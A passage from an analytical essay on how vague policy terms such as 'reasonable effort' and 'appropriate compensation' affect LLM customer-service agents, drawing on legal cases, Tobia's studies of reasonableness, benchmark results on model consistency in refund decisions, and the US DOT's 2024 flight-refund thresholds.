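They have no type for two clauses that contradict each other, which Cao's list includes.

The types can be hard to tell apart. Amazon requires returned goods to have their tags attached, their hygiene seals intact and their original packaging, but doesn't say whether one missing item rules out the return or only reduces the refund. Borkakoty and colleagues list this as coordination ambiguity, but silence is the better label, because no reading of "and" would supply the missing consequence. A clause can also have several gaps at once, and their 40 test tasks average about three types each.

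**Ambiguity** is the easiest to repair because the two readings already exist and someone just has to pick one. If the airline adds that a flight counts as business when the passenger holds a business-class ticket at the time of the request, the upgraded passenger can cancel.

Where a policy is **silent**, someone still has to decide what it should say. For example, passengers might cancel and rebook to get around a ban on changes. Cao proposes telling the agent not to suggest this unless the customer explicitly asks for it. That is a new rule about what the airline is willing to allow, so someone with authority over the policy should approve it.

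When two clauses conflict, the company has to delete one or state which one prevails. Explaining either in more detail does not help while both still apply.

**Vagueness** remains after a clarifying sentence, though the borderline cases may change. Suppose a shop defines "unused" as "not used beyond what is needed to inspect the item". A kettle that a customer boiled once to test it now fairly clearly counts as unused. But if another customer boiled hers three times because the first two cups tasted of plastic, it is unclear whether she was still inspecting it. The definition is still an improvement, because the agent now knows what kind of use to excuse.

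Mistaking one kind of gap for another wastes effort or does harm. A team that mistakes vagueness for ambiguity will keep adding sentences to try to settle the term's meaning, while one that mistakes silence for vagueness will tell the agent to "use good judgment" about something the company ought to decide.

### The parts of "reasonable effort"

One way to find out what a vague term depends on is to lay out cases with different verdicts and see which facts differ.

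| Case | Attempts | Channel | Time span | Could the messages arrive? | Did the customer answer? | Reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Email and phone | 48 hours | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | Email | 1 hour | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | 3 | Phone | 10 minutes | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | 2 | Email | Not given | No | No | No |
| 5 | 1 | Not given | Not given | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 2 | Email | 6 hours | Yes | No | Borderline |

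If the customer replies, or the address is known to bounce, that alone settles the matter. Otherwise, the number of attempts, the channels used and the time between attempts can partly make up for one another. For example, a phone call might justify a shorter wait.

How much is enough also depends on what the customer stands to lose and how much another attempt would burden the shop. American lawyers have a formula for weighing such things, called the Hand formula after the judge Learned Hand. Under it, a person who leaves out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

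In case 6 the precaution would be a phone call and another day's wait. Suppose these would cost the shop $4 and have a 25% chance of saving an order that the customer would otherwise lose. The customer has not paid, so her loss is the extra she would have to pay elsewhere rather than $900. If the discount has ended and that extra is $80, P × L = 0.25 × $80 = $20, which is more than $4, so two emails were not enough. For a $15 order that would cost $2 more elsewhere, P × L is only $0.50, so two emails were enough. The formula shows why the price of the order matters, but all these numbers are invented, and a shop would struggle to estimate the customer's loss.

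The clause also leaves open whose effort to use as the standard. A clerk with sixty failed payments to handle by evening cannot phone everyone, while an agent can send messages at any hour for almost nothing, so two emails can look like a reasonable effort from the clerk but too little from the agent. Some contracts for the purchase of a company settle this point with what the law firm Quinn Emanuel describes as "inward-facing" provisions, which set the expected effort by the buyer's typical practices with its own products. The shop could likewise measure the agent against what its own staff do for orders of similar value, or against what a careful employee would do with the agent's tools.

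### What people do and what they should do

Even with the comparison fixed, "reasonable" could mean usual conduct or proper conduct. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, give the example of a grocery store that must clean up a spill within a reasonable time. That could mean the time most stores take or the time a store should take.

Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, tested how ordinary people use the word "reasonable". He asked Americans recruited online for numbers, such as the reasonable number of minutes to wait on the phone for customer service. He compared their answers with other people's estimates of the average and the ideal number. If reasonableness were unrelated to either, about a third of the answers would fall between the two by chance.

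In the first experiment, 48 people judged 20 everyday quantities, and the mean "reasonable" answer fell between the average and the ideal for 17 of them. In the second, 59 people judged the same quantities while imagining themselves on a jury, and the mean answer fell in between for 18. In the third, 217 people in four groups judged 13 quantities closer to real legal disputes, with each group giving either the average, ideal, reasonable or legally reasonable amount. The mean answers for both "reasonable" and "legally reasonable" fell between the average and the ideal for 11 of the 13 quantities.

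| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Reasonable | Legally reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on hold for customer service | 15.0 | 5.8 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| Weeks to return a product bought online | 3.6 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 17.1 | 6.9 | 11.0 | 9.6 |

The legally reasonable time on hold is about 70% of the way from the average to the ideal, since (15.0 − 8.6) / (15.0 − 5.8) ≈ 0.70, but for returns the figure is only about 38%. Because the position varies, a shop cannot calculate what is reasonable by taking the midpoint.

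The results are weaker in the third experiment, where the ideal alone predicted the plain "reasonable" answers almost as well as the ideal and the average together. The evidence favoured using both by only about 2 to 1, compared with more than 1,000 to 1 when people imagined a legal setting. Different people estimated the average, the ideal and the reasonable amount, so the experiments show a pattern in group means but don't show that any one person blends the average and the ideal.

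In *The Nature of Reasonableness*, Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) repeated the study with 2,351 people in ten countries and 33 quantities. In nine countries, the median legally reasonable answer lay between the average and the ideal, or equalled one of them, for 85% to 100% of the questions. In India, the figure was 30%, which is no better than chance. The Indian answers were also odd in other ways, such as an "ideal" share of bullied pupils that was higher than the average share, so the data may be at fault. The amounts varied a lot between countries. For example, Germans thought a landlord should give 48 hours' notice before entering, and Americans 24.

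Cost calculations such as the Hand formula don't seem to explain how people judge what is reasonable. Tobia and colleagues describe an experiment by Christopher Jaeger in which 99 Americans judged whether a defendant had been negligent. Their verdicts depended on whether 10% or 90% of people would have taken the precaution, but not on whether it was worth its cost. The instructions mentioned "ordinary care", which may have steered them towards custom, although real jury instructions use similar words. In a survey of more than 600 American law professors, 84% thought custom should inform what counts as reasonable, 70% thought what is good or fair should, and only 40% thought efficiency should.

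Custom does not settle what counts as reasonable either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal court held that reasonable care is usually the care common in a trade, but that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt new devices. Even if every online shop cancelled orders after one unanswered email, that would not make one email a reasonable effort.

A shop can measure both ends of the range. Suppose its staff wait ten hours on average before cancelling and think the ideal wait is 48. Tobia's results suggest that customers would find a two-hour wait unreasonable and would not expect a week. The shop should make both measurements before the agent takes over, because afterwards the average will mostly reflect how long the agent waits.

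Whoever judges past cases for the shop should not know their outcomes. Tobia and colleagues report a study in which mock jurors assessed therapists who had judged how dangerous a patient was. When jurors learned that the patient had later become violent, 24% rated the therapist negligent, compared with 6% when they learned that he had not. A supervisor who knows that the customer in case 6 complained to the press is likely to judge the two emails more harshly.

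### "Reasonable efforts" in court

Contract lawyers often write as if "best efforts" demanded more than "reasonable efforts". Thau (2021), in *Is This Really the Best We Can Do*, imagines a boy who will get a puppy for trying to earn straight As, and who may choose whether he must make his "best efforts" or his "reasonable efforts". Most people would tell him to choose "reasonable", but most American courts see no difference. English courts seem to rank such phrases to some extent, according to Weil's *The Supposed Hierarchy of Efforts Clauses*.

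The Delaware Supreme Court interpreted two of these phrases in a dispute over a merger between the energy companies Williams and Energy Transfer. The acquirer wanted to abandon the deal after the energy market declined, and its tax lawyers then decided they could not issue an opinion the deal required. According to Taft's *"Efforts" Covenants in Delaware Contracts*, the court held that "commercially reasonable efforts" and "reasonable best efforts" both required the parties "to take all reasonable steps to solve problems and consummate the transaction". Skadden's *‘Reasonable Efforts’ Clauses in Delaware* (2018) describes a later case in which a court applied the same standard to Akorn's duty to keep its business running normally before a takeover.

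"All reasonable steps" is a stricter test than "a reasonable effort" suggests. In case 6, the two emails might amount to a reasonable effort overall. But phoning the customer about a $900 order was also a reasonable step, and the agent did not take it, so it probably did too little under the Delaware test. The test is still vague because someone has to decide which steps are reasonable, but a supervisor can check the log for a specific omission, which is easier than judging the effort as a whole.

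Replacing "reasonable" with "best" in a policy is therefore a poor way to ask for more effort. The Delaware court's chief justice suggested in a footnote that one standard could be weaker than another, but Adams Drafting's *Just When I Thought I Was Out* reports finding only two other American opinions that endorse such a difference, and neither explains it. A shop that wants more effort for expensive orders should name the extra steps.

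A party that may choose how to meet an obligation can still breach it by doing too little. Johnson & Johnson bought the medical robotics company Auris for $3.4 billion and promised further payments if Auris's products reached certain milestones. Potter Anderson's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* notes that such clauses give the buyer discretion in its approach but oblige it to make an effort. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court largely upheld a ruling against Johnson & Johnson, agreeing that it had breached that obligation. Likewise, an agent that may choose between email and phone can breach the clause about failed payments by using both poorly.

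A duty to make an effort also has limits. In one case, sanctions interfered with US dollar payments to the shipping company MUR, and the other party offered euros instead. MUR refused, relying on a clause that excused it from performing if "reasonable endeavours" could not solve the problem. Mayer Brown's *Do reasonable endeavours require accepting non-contractual performance to reach a reasonable outcome?* (2024) reports that the UK Supreme Court unanimously sided with MUR because the contract entitled it to dollars. By the same reasoning, an agent that must make a reasonable effort to save an order need not accept a cheque if the shop takes only cards.

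### "Appropriate" and its missing purpose

Deleting an open-textured term from a clause shows how much the term contributes. Without "reasonable", the agent would only have to make "an effort to reach the customer", and the single email in case 2 would be enough. Deleting "appropriate" from the other invented clause leaves "may offer compensation", which changes very little because nobody would read it as permission to offer $5,000.

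"Appropriate" adds so little because an amount can only be appropriate for some purpose, and the clause does not give one. "Reasonable effort" at least has an aim, reaching the customer. Suppose the customer in case 2 lost a $60 order and the same goods now cost $72. If the purpose of compensation is to make up for her loss, the appropriate amount is $12. If the purpose is to apologise, a $10 voucher may be enough, whatever she lost. If the purpose is to keep her as a customer, $40 might be sensible if she orders every week, and nothing if she is about to move abroad.

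The purpose also determines which facts matter. The customer's past orders have no bearing on her loss, but they help determine whether the shop wants to keep her. An agent that doesn't know the purpose may give a regular customer more than a new one for the same mistake, even though nobody at the company decided that it should. The airline's policy avoids this by offering its $50 certificate "as a gesture", which makes clear that the amount need not match the passenger's loss.

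Patel and colleagues observe that the most common legal test of whether behaviour is appropriate is whether it was reasonable. "Reasonable compensation" would be slightly better for the shop, because it suggests a comparison with what other shops pay and what they ought to pay. But people could answer Tobia's questions because each was about a specific activity and specified a unit. Someone asked to name a reasonable amount of compensation would still have to guess what it was for.

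In some clauses, "appropriate" calls for no judgment. If the agent must transfer a customer to "the appropriate department", the company already knows which department handles which problem, so the policy can simply list them. An auditor should therefore check each occurrence of the word separately instead of writing one definition for the whole policy.

### A worksheet for the invented clause

Cao's four tests reveal several gaps in the clause about failed payments. The clause does not cover a customer who left no working email address or phone number (scope), or one who answers promptly but asks for a week to pay (boundary). If another clause forbids calls after 9 p.m., it is unclear whether the agent must wait until morning to phone or may cancel without calling (composition).

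The assumption test picks out the word "reach", whose meaning the writer took for granted. It could mean getting a message to the customer or getting a response. On the first reading, the agent in case 2 reached the customer as soon as the email arrived and could cancel an hour later without breaking the policy. That would defeat the purpose of giving her a chance to pay, but the writer can rule out this reading with one sentence.

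| Question | Entry for the clause |
|---|---|
| What is the clause for? | To give customers a chance to fix the payment without making the shop hold the goods indefinitely |
| Does the software enforce it? | No. The tool checks only that the payment failed and the order has not shipped |
| Ambiguity | "Reach". Add: "The customer counts as reached once they reply or fix the payment." |
| Silence | No working contact details, or a customer who asks for more time. The shop must decide what the agent should do |
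| Possible conflict | A ban on late calls. State that the agent must wait until it may call, if a call is needed |
| Vagueness | "Reasonable" |
| Facts that settle a case | A reply from the customer is enough (case 5). Messages that the agent knows cannot arrive do not count (case 4) |
| Facts to weigh | Attempts, channels, spacing, time of day, the customer's likely loss, the cost of another attempt and of holding the goods |
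| Whose effort is the comparison? | A careful employee of this shop with the agent's tools |
| Usual or proper conduct? | Somewhere between what staff do now and what they think they should do |
| What is still undecided? | How long to wait, and whether to phone, when the order is expensive (case 6) |

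## Leaving the term undefined and measuring how agents differ

A company can also leave a term such as "reasonable effort" or "unused condition" undefined and let the agent decide each case. This takes no drafting and keeps the term flexible, so a numeric threshold, a list of examples or a judge model is worth adding only if it works better. Because the agent still has to act before the conversation ends, the company needs to know whether the agent would make the same decision if the case came up again, and whether another model would make that decision too.

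### Forty returns with several defensible outcomes

Borkakoty and colleagues built DRIP-R to measure this. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 500 return requests, each depending on at least one gap in Amazon's policy. In one, a customer Amazon has warned about "abuse of the return service" wants to send back three items that arrived 11 days ago. The customer tested the headphones for two hours, used the wall adapter once and never opened the laptop cover. The outcome could depend on "unused condition" or on "reasonable use".

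An expert narrowed the pool to 60 tasks, and the researchers had a model decide each one three times. They kept the 35 tasks on which its answers varied and five of the others. Because the model's answers had already varied on most of these 40 tasks, the experiment can't show how often agents disagree about returns in general.

The 400 scenarios pair each task with ten invented customers who differ in personality, age, income and way of speaking. Four models played the agent: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, from April and August 2025, and two models that anyone can download, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. GPT-4o-mini played the customer and withheld some facts until the agent asked for them. A conversation could end in a full refund, a partial refund, a gift card, a replacement, a refusal or a transfer to a person, or with the customer giving up.

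### How often the models agreed

All four models reached the same outcome in 4.2% of the scenarios, each reached a different outcome in 13.3%, and some but not all of them agreed in the rest.

The four models agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Across all the conversations, 34% ended in a full refund, 18% in a refusal, 16% in a transfer, 13% in a partial refund, 8% with the customer giving up, 6% in a replacement and about 5% in a gift card. If four models picked outcomes at random in these proportions, all four would agree in about 1.5% of scenarios and all would differ in about 23%. Any two of them would match about 20% of the time.

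Borkakoty and colleagues also ran each model three times on 98 of the scenarios and counted how often two runs matched. If two runs end in a refund and the third in a refusal, one of the three pairs matches, or 33%. The share of matching pairs was 69.5% for GPT-4.1, 46.7% for Qwen, 34.2% for GPT-5 and 28.6% for GPT-OSS.

The paper contrasts these figures with the 4.2%, but that comparison is unfair because the 4.2% requires four models to match at once. It is better to compare them with the match rates for pairs of different models. Models from different companies matched in 26.7% of scenarios on average. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 matched in 21.1%, which is close to chance. GPT-4.1 and Qwen matched in 41.7%, which is more often than GPT-5 matched itself.

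When a shop's agent has low self-agreement, a customer who is refused a refund can open a new chat and may get a different decision. If the agent grants a certain kind of refund half the time, and the earlier refusals don't appear in the records, a customer who tries up to three times has an 87.5% chance of getting it.

The results differ somewhat by the main type of gap in the task. The table gives the percentage of matching pairs.

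| Main type of gap | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Qwen | GPT-OSS | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 66.7 | 33.3 | 52.1 | 35.0 | 46.8 |
| Coordination ambiguity | 60.0 | 35.3 | 46.3 | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| Incompleteness | 80.0 | 25.6 | 47.9 | 23.3 | 44.2 |
| Missing condition | 64.7 | 31.2 | 30.3 | 20.0 | 36.6 |
| Semantic ambiguity | 75.9 | 42.6 | 52.4 | 33.3 | 51.1 |

Vagueness did not make the models less consistent than the other gaps did. But the differences are hard to interpret. Most of these figures have a margin of error of 11 to 14 percentage points, and those for semantic ambiguity come from only two tasks. Vagueness also occurs in 85% of the 40 tasks, including many where the researchers counted something else as the main gap.

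All 40 tasks contain gaps, so they can't show how consistent the same models would be under a clear clause. Cao's audit of the simulated airline offers a rough comparison, using a partly different set of three models. Between repeated trials, their success varied 1.62 times as much on the seven tasks affected by an unclear clause as on the other tasks.

### The customer's personality and the agent's manner

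Borkakoty and colleagues tested whether the customer's personality affected the outcome. They had a judge model, calibrated against human ratings, score how well each conversation served the customer's goals and how well it served the company's interests. They then subtracted the company score from the customer score and correlated the difference with the customer's personality traits. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

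| Trait of the simulated customer | Correlation with a result favouring the customer |
|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 0.109 |
| Extraversion | 0.077 |
| Agreeableness | −0.054 |

Anxious and outgoing customers did slightly better, and agreeable ones slightly worse. The largest effect, for neuroticism, accounts for only about 1% of the variation in ranking (0.109² ≈ 0.012). All three effects are statistically significant by the paper's tests, but there were only ten customers, each in 160 conversations, so a trait's effect is hard to separate from the other characteristics of the few customers who had it. The result for agreeableness (p = 0.026) would also not be significant after a standard correction for testing five traits.

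Real customers might produce larger effects, because an anxious customer played by GPT-4o-mini may put less pressure on the agent than a real one would. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing the customer in τ-bench with 31 language models in the same role. The models were too polite and too cooperative, and they rarely got angry when the agent made mistakes. GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1 on a scale of resemblance to human customers, while people compared with one another scored 92.7.

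The agent's own manner had a clearer effect on refusals. The researchers wrote five versions, ranging from "direct", which applies the policy strictly and briefly, to "very helpful", which puts the customer first and may bend small rules. In all four models, the direct agents refused most often and the very helpful ones least often. The association between manner and refusal was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V), which is modest but larger than any of the personality effects.

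An agent with permission to bend rules predictably refuses less, but the models differed in what they did instead. Some gave more refunds, while others transferred more customers to a person. The experiment changed tone and leniency together, so it doesn't show whether a friendly tone alone would reduce refusals. A company that rewrites its agent's tone should check the refund rate before and after.

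### Open tasks or unreliable models

The disagreement could mean that the tasks have no single right answer, or that the models apply the policy badly. To find out, Borkakoty and colleagues gave ten of the tasks to human annotators (three according to the paper's appendix, two according to its main text). The annotators saw the task and the policy but no model's answer, and ticked every outcome that a customer service agent might plausibly choose.

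They found an average of 4.1 plausible outcomes per task, and at least three for every task. They disagreed about at least one outcome in nine of the ten tasks. The average overlap between their lists, the number of outcomes on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was 0.46. For example, if one person ticks full refund, partial refund and refusal, and another ticks full refund, refusal and transfer, they share two outcomes out of four, an overlap of 0.5.

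This is good evidence that the tasks are open, since even a single annotator usually accepted several outcomes. It is weaker evidence that people would disagree as much as the models did, because nobody asked the annotators to decide a case. Two people can list different plausible outcomes and still both choose a full refund. No customer service staff handled the same requests, so we don't know whether the agents are less consistent than the people they would replace.

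The openness of a task also doesn't explain why the same model answers it differently on different runs. If a full refund and a partial refund are both defensible, an agent could still choose the full refund every time. GPT-4.1 was much more consistent than GPT-OSS on the same scenarios. The best interpretation is that the tasks are open and most of the models also decide them unreliably. But consistency is not enough, because a model can apply a poor reading of the policy every time.

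Some of the apparent unreliability comes from the simulated customer. GPT-4o-mini's replies vary at random, so the customer may reveal different facts in two runs of the same scenario, or give up in only one. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that switching the model that played the customer could also change agents' success rates in τ-bench's shop, by up to 9 percentage points.

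The number of outcome labels also affects the result. In a smaller version of the experiment, Borkakoty and colleagues paired 50 of the simulated airline's tasks with a policy based on Ryanair's. GPT-5's answers varied across three runs in 46 of 100 scenarios, but in 23 after the researchers merged labels with nearly the same meaning. GPT-4.1's answers varied in 16. The two models chose different outcomes in 47% of the scenarios, so a model that is fairly consistent across runs can still often disagree with another.

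### Newer models and fixed facts

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed the simulated customer in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. In October 2026 they gave newer models a short policy and a fixed sheet of facts, and asked them to approve or deny a request. In one case, a customer wants a refund for a game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours, because an update removed the online mode that the shop had advertised. The policy guarantees refunds only for games played for less than two hours and leaves other requests to review.

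One of the researchers wrote 310 requests meant to be borderline under nine real policies, including those of Airbnb, Best Buy and eBay. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided each request four times and gave conflicting decisions on 65 (21%). This suggests that a current model can be fairly consistent on borderline cases when the facts are fixed and there are only two possible answers, although four runs will miss some inconsistency.

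OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna then decided those 65 requests six times each and gave the same answer every time on 45 of them. One model may therefore answer consistently where another doesn't, so a shop can't find its doubtful cases by testing one model. Three people reached a consensus to approve or deny 39 of the 40 requests they reviewed from the same set. For many of these requests, DeepSeek's inconsistency seems to come more from the model than from the policy, though people who discuss a case may also reach a consensus on a question the policy leaves open.

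Changing a model's settings can matter as much as changing the model. On 34 other requests, under invented policies, DeepSeek approved 54% when it answered directly and 25% when it reasoned first, given the same policies and facts. A shop that switches on reasoning could therefore halve its approvals in doubtful cases without changing its policy.

The amount of compensation agents offer also varies. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, compared the goodwill payments that seven models offered for simulated complaints. In retail, Qwen3-32B offered almost four times as much on average as Llama 3.3 70B (41.9 against 11.0). The two models that handled complaints best, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, offered similar average amounts in retail, but GPT-5 offered 30% more to airline customers. If a shop tells its agent only to offer "appropriate compensation",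 the model it chooses may largely determine how much it pays.

### Measuring disagreement about one clause

A shop can run a small version of these experiments on its own clause before deciding whether to rewrite it:

1. Write the case as a fixed log, with the clause and its purpose, so that no simulated customer adds variation.
2. Choose the possible answers and merge any that make no practical difference.
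3. Run several models at least ten times each, with the settings they would have in real use.
4. Ask at least five people who know the policy to decide the case separately, without seeing the models' answers or what happened afterwards.
5. Repeat all this with a clear case as a check.

Asking a model how vague the clause is seems to be a poor substitute for these steps. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested this on 20 university speech policies and found that the model's ratings barely tracked how much people disagreed when they applied the policies to real cases. Having a model play different people and judge the cases one by one worked better, but its correlation with human disagreement was 0.48, which is too weak to replace asking people.

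Suppose the shop tests case 6, the two emails over six hours about a $900 order, and asks whether the effort was reasonable. The agreement rate is the number of matching pairs of answers divided by the number of all pairs. Ten runs make 45 pairs. If nine runs say yes and one says no, the nine make 36 matching pairs, so the rate is 36/45 = 80%. The other invented results work the same way:

| Who decided case 6 | Yes | No | Agreement rate |
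|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, ten runs | 9 | 1 | 36/45 = 80% |
| Model B, ten runs | 5 | 5 | 20/45 = 44% |
| Model C, ten runs | 2 | 8 | 29/45 = 64% |
| Five supervisors | 3 | 2 | 4/10 = 40% |

The supervisors' rate is the lowest possible for five people answering a yes-or-no question, so the case is open. Model B is no more consistent than a coin toss. Models A and C are more consistent but usually give opposite answers. A run of A gives the same answer as a run of C only 26% of the time (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), so replacing A with C would reverse the decision for most customers in this position.

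Dong and colleagues' formula separates disagreement within each model from disagreement between models. Let x be a model's share of yes answers and x̄ the average of x across the models. Total disagreement is 4x̄(1 − x̄), which runs from 0 when every answer is the same to 1 when the answers split evenly. Here x̄ is 0.53, so the total is almost exactly 1. The average of 4x(1 − x) over the three models is 0.67, which is the part due to inconsistency within each model. The remaining 0.33 comes from differences between the models and is the only part that choosing a single model would remove.

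If a model answers yes in five of ten runs, its true rate of yes answers could be anywhere from about 24% to 76%. With 100 runs and the same even split, the range would narrow to about 40% to 60%. Case 2, where the agent sent one email and cancelled an hour later, is the clear case, so it tests whether the models understand the clause. If they also split on case 2, they have misunderstood the clause, and their split on case 6 is little evidence that the clause is vague.

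The shop can repeat the test after it rewrites the clause, and should then check the answers as well as the agreement rates. An agent that always cancels has a perfect agreement rate but is wrong in cases 2, 3 and 4.

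## Replacing the term with a number

Suppose the invented shop's policy required at least two attempts to reach the customer instead of a "reasonable effort". Supervisors who disagree about what is reasonable could still agree on whether the agent's log showed two attempts. The shop could also build this check into its cancellation tool, so that the tool would not cancel an order until the log showed two attempts, even if the model tried to cancel sooner.

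### Setting a threshold

The shop cares whether the customer had a fair chance to fix the payment, but its logs don't record that, so it first has to find a measurable substitute. The logs do record how many times the agent tried to reach the customer and how long it waited before cancelling. Waiting time is probably the better substitute, because a customer who is at work needs time more than a second reminder.

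The shop can choose the value by comparing the gain from a longer wait with its cost. Suppose it runs a trial in which it cancels no order until two days after the payment fails. Out of 1,000 customers, 500 fix the payment within 6 hours of the first message, 700 within 24 hours and 730 within 48. Holding an unpaid order costs the shop $1 a day, and each order saved is worth $8 to the shop and the customer together.

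| Change in the wait | Orders saved | Gain | Cost of holding unpaid orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 6 to 24 hours | 200 | $1,600 | At most $375 |
| From 24 to 48 hours | 30 | $240 | At least $270 |

On these invented figures, 24 hours is better than 6 or 48, but the calculation uses an average order. If saving an expensive order is worth $80 and everything else stays the same, the second day gains 30 × $80 = $2,400, well above its cost. A 24-hour limit therefore suits most of the shop's customers but is too short for some with expensive orders.

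The shop then has to define which message starts the wait. Suppose the agent emails at 9:00 on Monday and again at 9:00 on Tuesday, then cancels a minute later. It has waited 24 hours since the first message but only one minute since the second. Counting from the last message discourages reminders, because each one restarts the wait.

Finally, the shop should test the rule on cases 1 to 5, which have agreed answers. Case 6 has none, so the shop can't use it to check whether a rule is right.

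### "At least two attempts" in the six cases

Suppose the shop defines a reasonable effort as at least two attempts. The rule gives the right answer in case 1 (two emails and a call over 48 hours) and case 2 (one email and an hour's wait). It wrongly passes the three quick calls in case 3 and the two emails to a dead address in case 4, and it wrongly fails case 5, where the customer answered the only message. Case 6, with two emails over six hours about a $900 order, passes regardless of the price.

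Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it covers cases it should not, given its purpose, and under-inclusive when it misses cases it should cover. As a definition of reasonable effort, the two-attempt rule is over-inclusive in cases 3 and 4 and under-inclusive in case 5. The errors in cases 3 and 4 are more serious, because a customer loses an order without a fair chance to save it, while in case 5 the agent only has to send a pointless second message.

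Changing the number does not help, because cases 1 and 3 both have three attempts but opposite answers. The shop has to measure something else as well. The table shows what happens when the shop adds conditions to the two-attempt rule.

| Rule | Case 1 (yes) | Case 2 (no) | Case 3 (no) | Case 4 (no) | Case 5 (yes) | Case 6 (borderline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two attempts | Pass | Fail | Pass (wrong) | Pass (wrong) | Fail (wrong) | Pass |
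| Two attempts by two channels | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail (wrong) | Fail |
| Two attempts over 24 hours | Pass | Fail | Fail | Times not given | Fail (wrong) | Fail |
| Two attempts to a working address or number | Pass | Fail | Pass (wrong) | Fail | Fail (wrong) | Pass |
| All these conditions | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail (wrong) | Fail |
| All these conditions, or a reply | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |

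Requiring two channels fixes cases 3 and 4, but it fixes case 4 only by luck. An agent that sent one email to the dead address and made one phone call would pass with a single real attempt. The requirement also creates a new error when a customer has given only an email address. The agent could write to her every day for a week and still not be allowed to cancel, so the shop would have to hold the goods indefinitely.

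The 24-hour condition fixes case 3. It does not fix case 4 unless the two emails were sent close together, because waiting does not help when a message cannot be delivered. Twenty-four hours is also too long for some orders and too short for others. If flowers are due tomorrow morning, two calls and an email this afternoon are a reasonable effort, but they fail the rule. A 24-hour period that starts on Christmas Eve is probably too short.

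Requiring a working address fixes case 4, but the shop has to decide what "working" means, because a full mailbox may reject a message in the morning and accept one at noon. A message that lands in a spam folder still meets the requirement.

Even with all these conditions, the rule fails case 5, because none of them concerns replies. Once the shop adds that a reply is enough, the rule gets all five settled cases right. But if a customer replied on Tuesday that her new card would arrive on Friday, the rule would let the agent cancel at once.

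A perfect score on five cases is weak evidence that a rule works when the drafter added conditions until it got those five right. The shop should test the rule on settled cases that the drafter did not use. The flowers, the new card and the customer with only an email address are three such cases, and the final rule gets all three wrong.

Case 6 changed from a pass to a fail when the shop added either the condition about channels or the one about time. The shop needed those conditions because of the three quick calls in case 3. It has so decided what to do about a $900 order without anyone considering the customer's loss or the cost of keeping the goods.

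### "Significant" changes to flights

The US Department of Transportation replaced an open-textured term with numbers in 2024. It had long held that passengers were due a refund if an airline significantly changed their flight and they chose not to travel, but it had not defined "significant". Under the department's earlier guidance, quoted by the consumer group Elliott Advocacy, whether a passenger was due a refund depended on the length of the delay, the length of the flight and "your particular circumstances".

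Airlines set their own limits. In July 2020, for instance, Delta announced that it would refund delayed flights only if they were at least 120 minutes late. The passenger group FlyersRights complained that some airlines had lengthened their limits retroactively during the pandemic. The department agreed that some airlines had improperly made their policies less generous when disruptions rose.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Refunds and Other Consumer Protections* (2024) considered leaving "significant" undefined, setting fixed limits, or using a table in which the limit rose with the length of the journey, from two hours for trips of up to three hours to five hours for trips of more than ten. The department chose fixed limits. A passenger can now refuse to travel and get her money back if a domestic itinerary would leave at least three hours early or arrive at least three hours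 late. The limit is six hours for international itineraries. Some other changes count as significant too, such as a different departure airport or an extra connection.

The department rejected the table as too complex. Yet the same rule has a graduated limit for checked bags on international flights. According to the department's *What Airline Passengers Need to Know About DOT’s Automatic Refund Rule* (2024), the airline must refund the bag fee if it takes more than 15 or 30 hours to deliver the bag, depending on the length of the flight.

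The public comments show that the limits could have been set at quite different values. Airlines for America, the large carriers' trade association, asked for four hours on domestic trips and eight on international ones. The passenger group FlyersRights asked for two and three hours, and Travelers United, another passenger group, asked for 90 minutes. About 500 individuals commented on the proposed limits, and 85% of them supported three and six hours.

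The department also had to decide when to start counting a delay. Airlines wanted the count to restart whenever a passenger accepted a new time. The department gave the example of a domestic flight that ends up eight hours late because the airline keeps adding two hours to its estimate. If each new estimate restarted the count, the delay would never reach three hours. The rule therefore measures every change from the times on the original ticket.

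### Passengers who gained and lost

Passengers gained if their airline had used a longer or unclear limit, and everyone can now look up a single minimum. Some of Delta's domestic passengers were worse off. Delta's *Am I Experiencing a Delayed or Canceled Flight?* offers refunds for delays of more than 120 minutes on tickets issued before 28 October 2024, and otherwise uses three and six hours. The new refund rules took effect that day and were more lenient on airlines than Delta's old standard, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *What you need to know about new airline refund rules* (2024). Delta's *Contract of Carriage* now sets the limit at 180 minutes, though it also allows a refund when a change makes the passenger miss a connection.

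The attorneys general of 32 states had warned that airlines with short limits might lengthen them. The department replied that these airlines were free to keep their limits, encouraged them to do so, and expected competition to produce policies better than the minimum. At least one airline still had such a policy in 2025. Spirit Airlines' *Contract of Carriage* (2025) offered refunds for delays of more than two hours, and for changes of more than one hour that the airline made over a week before departure.

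Under the federal rule, a domestic passenger has no right to a refund if her flight will arrive 2 hours and 59 minutes late, but she does if it will arrive 3 hours late. Any exact limit treats some nearly identical cases differently, but the department wanted one that passengers and airline staff could apply without examining each journey.

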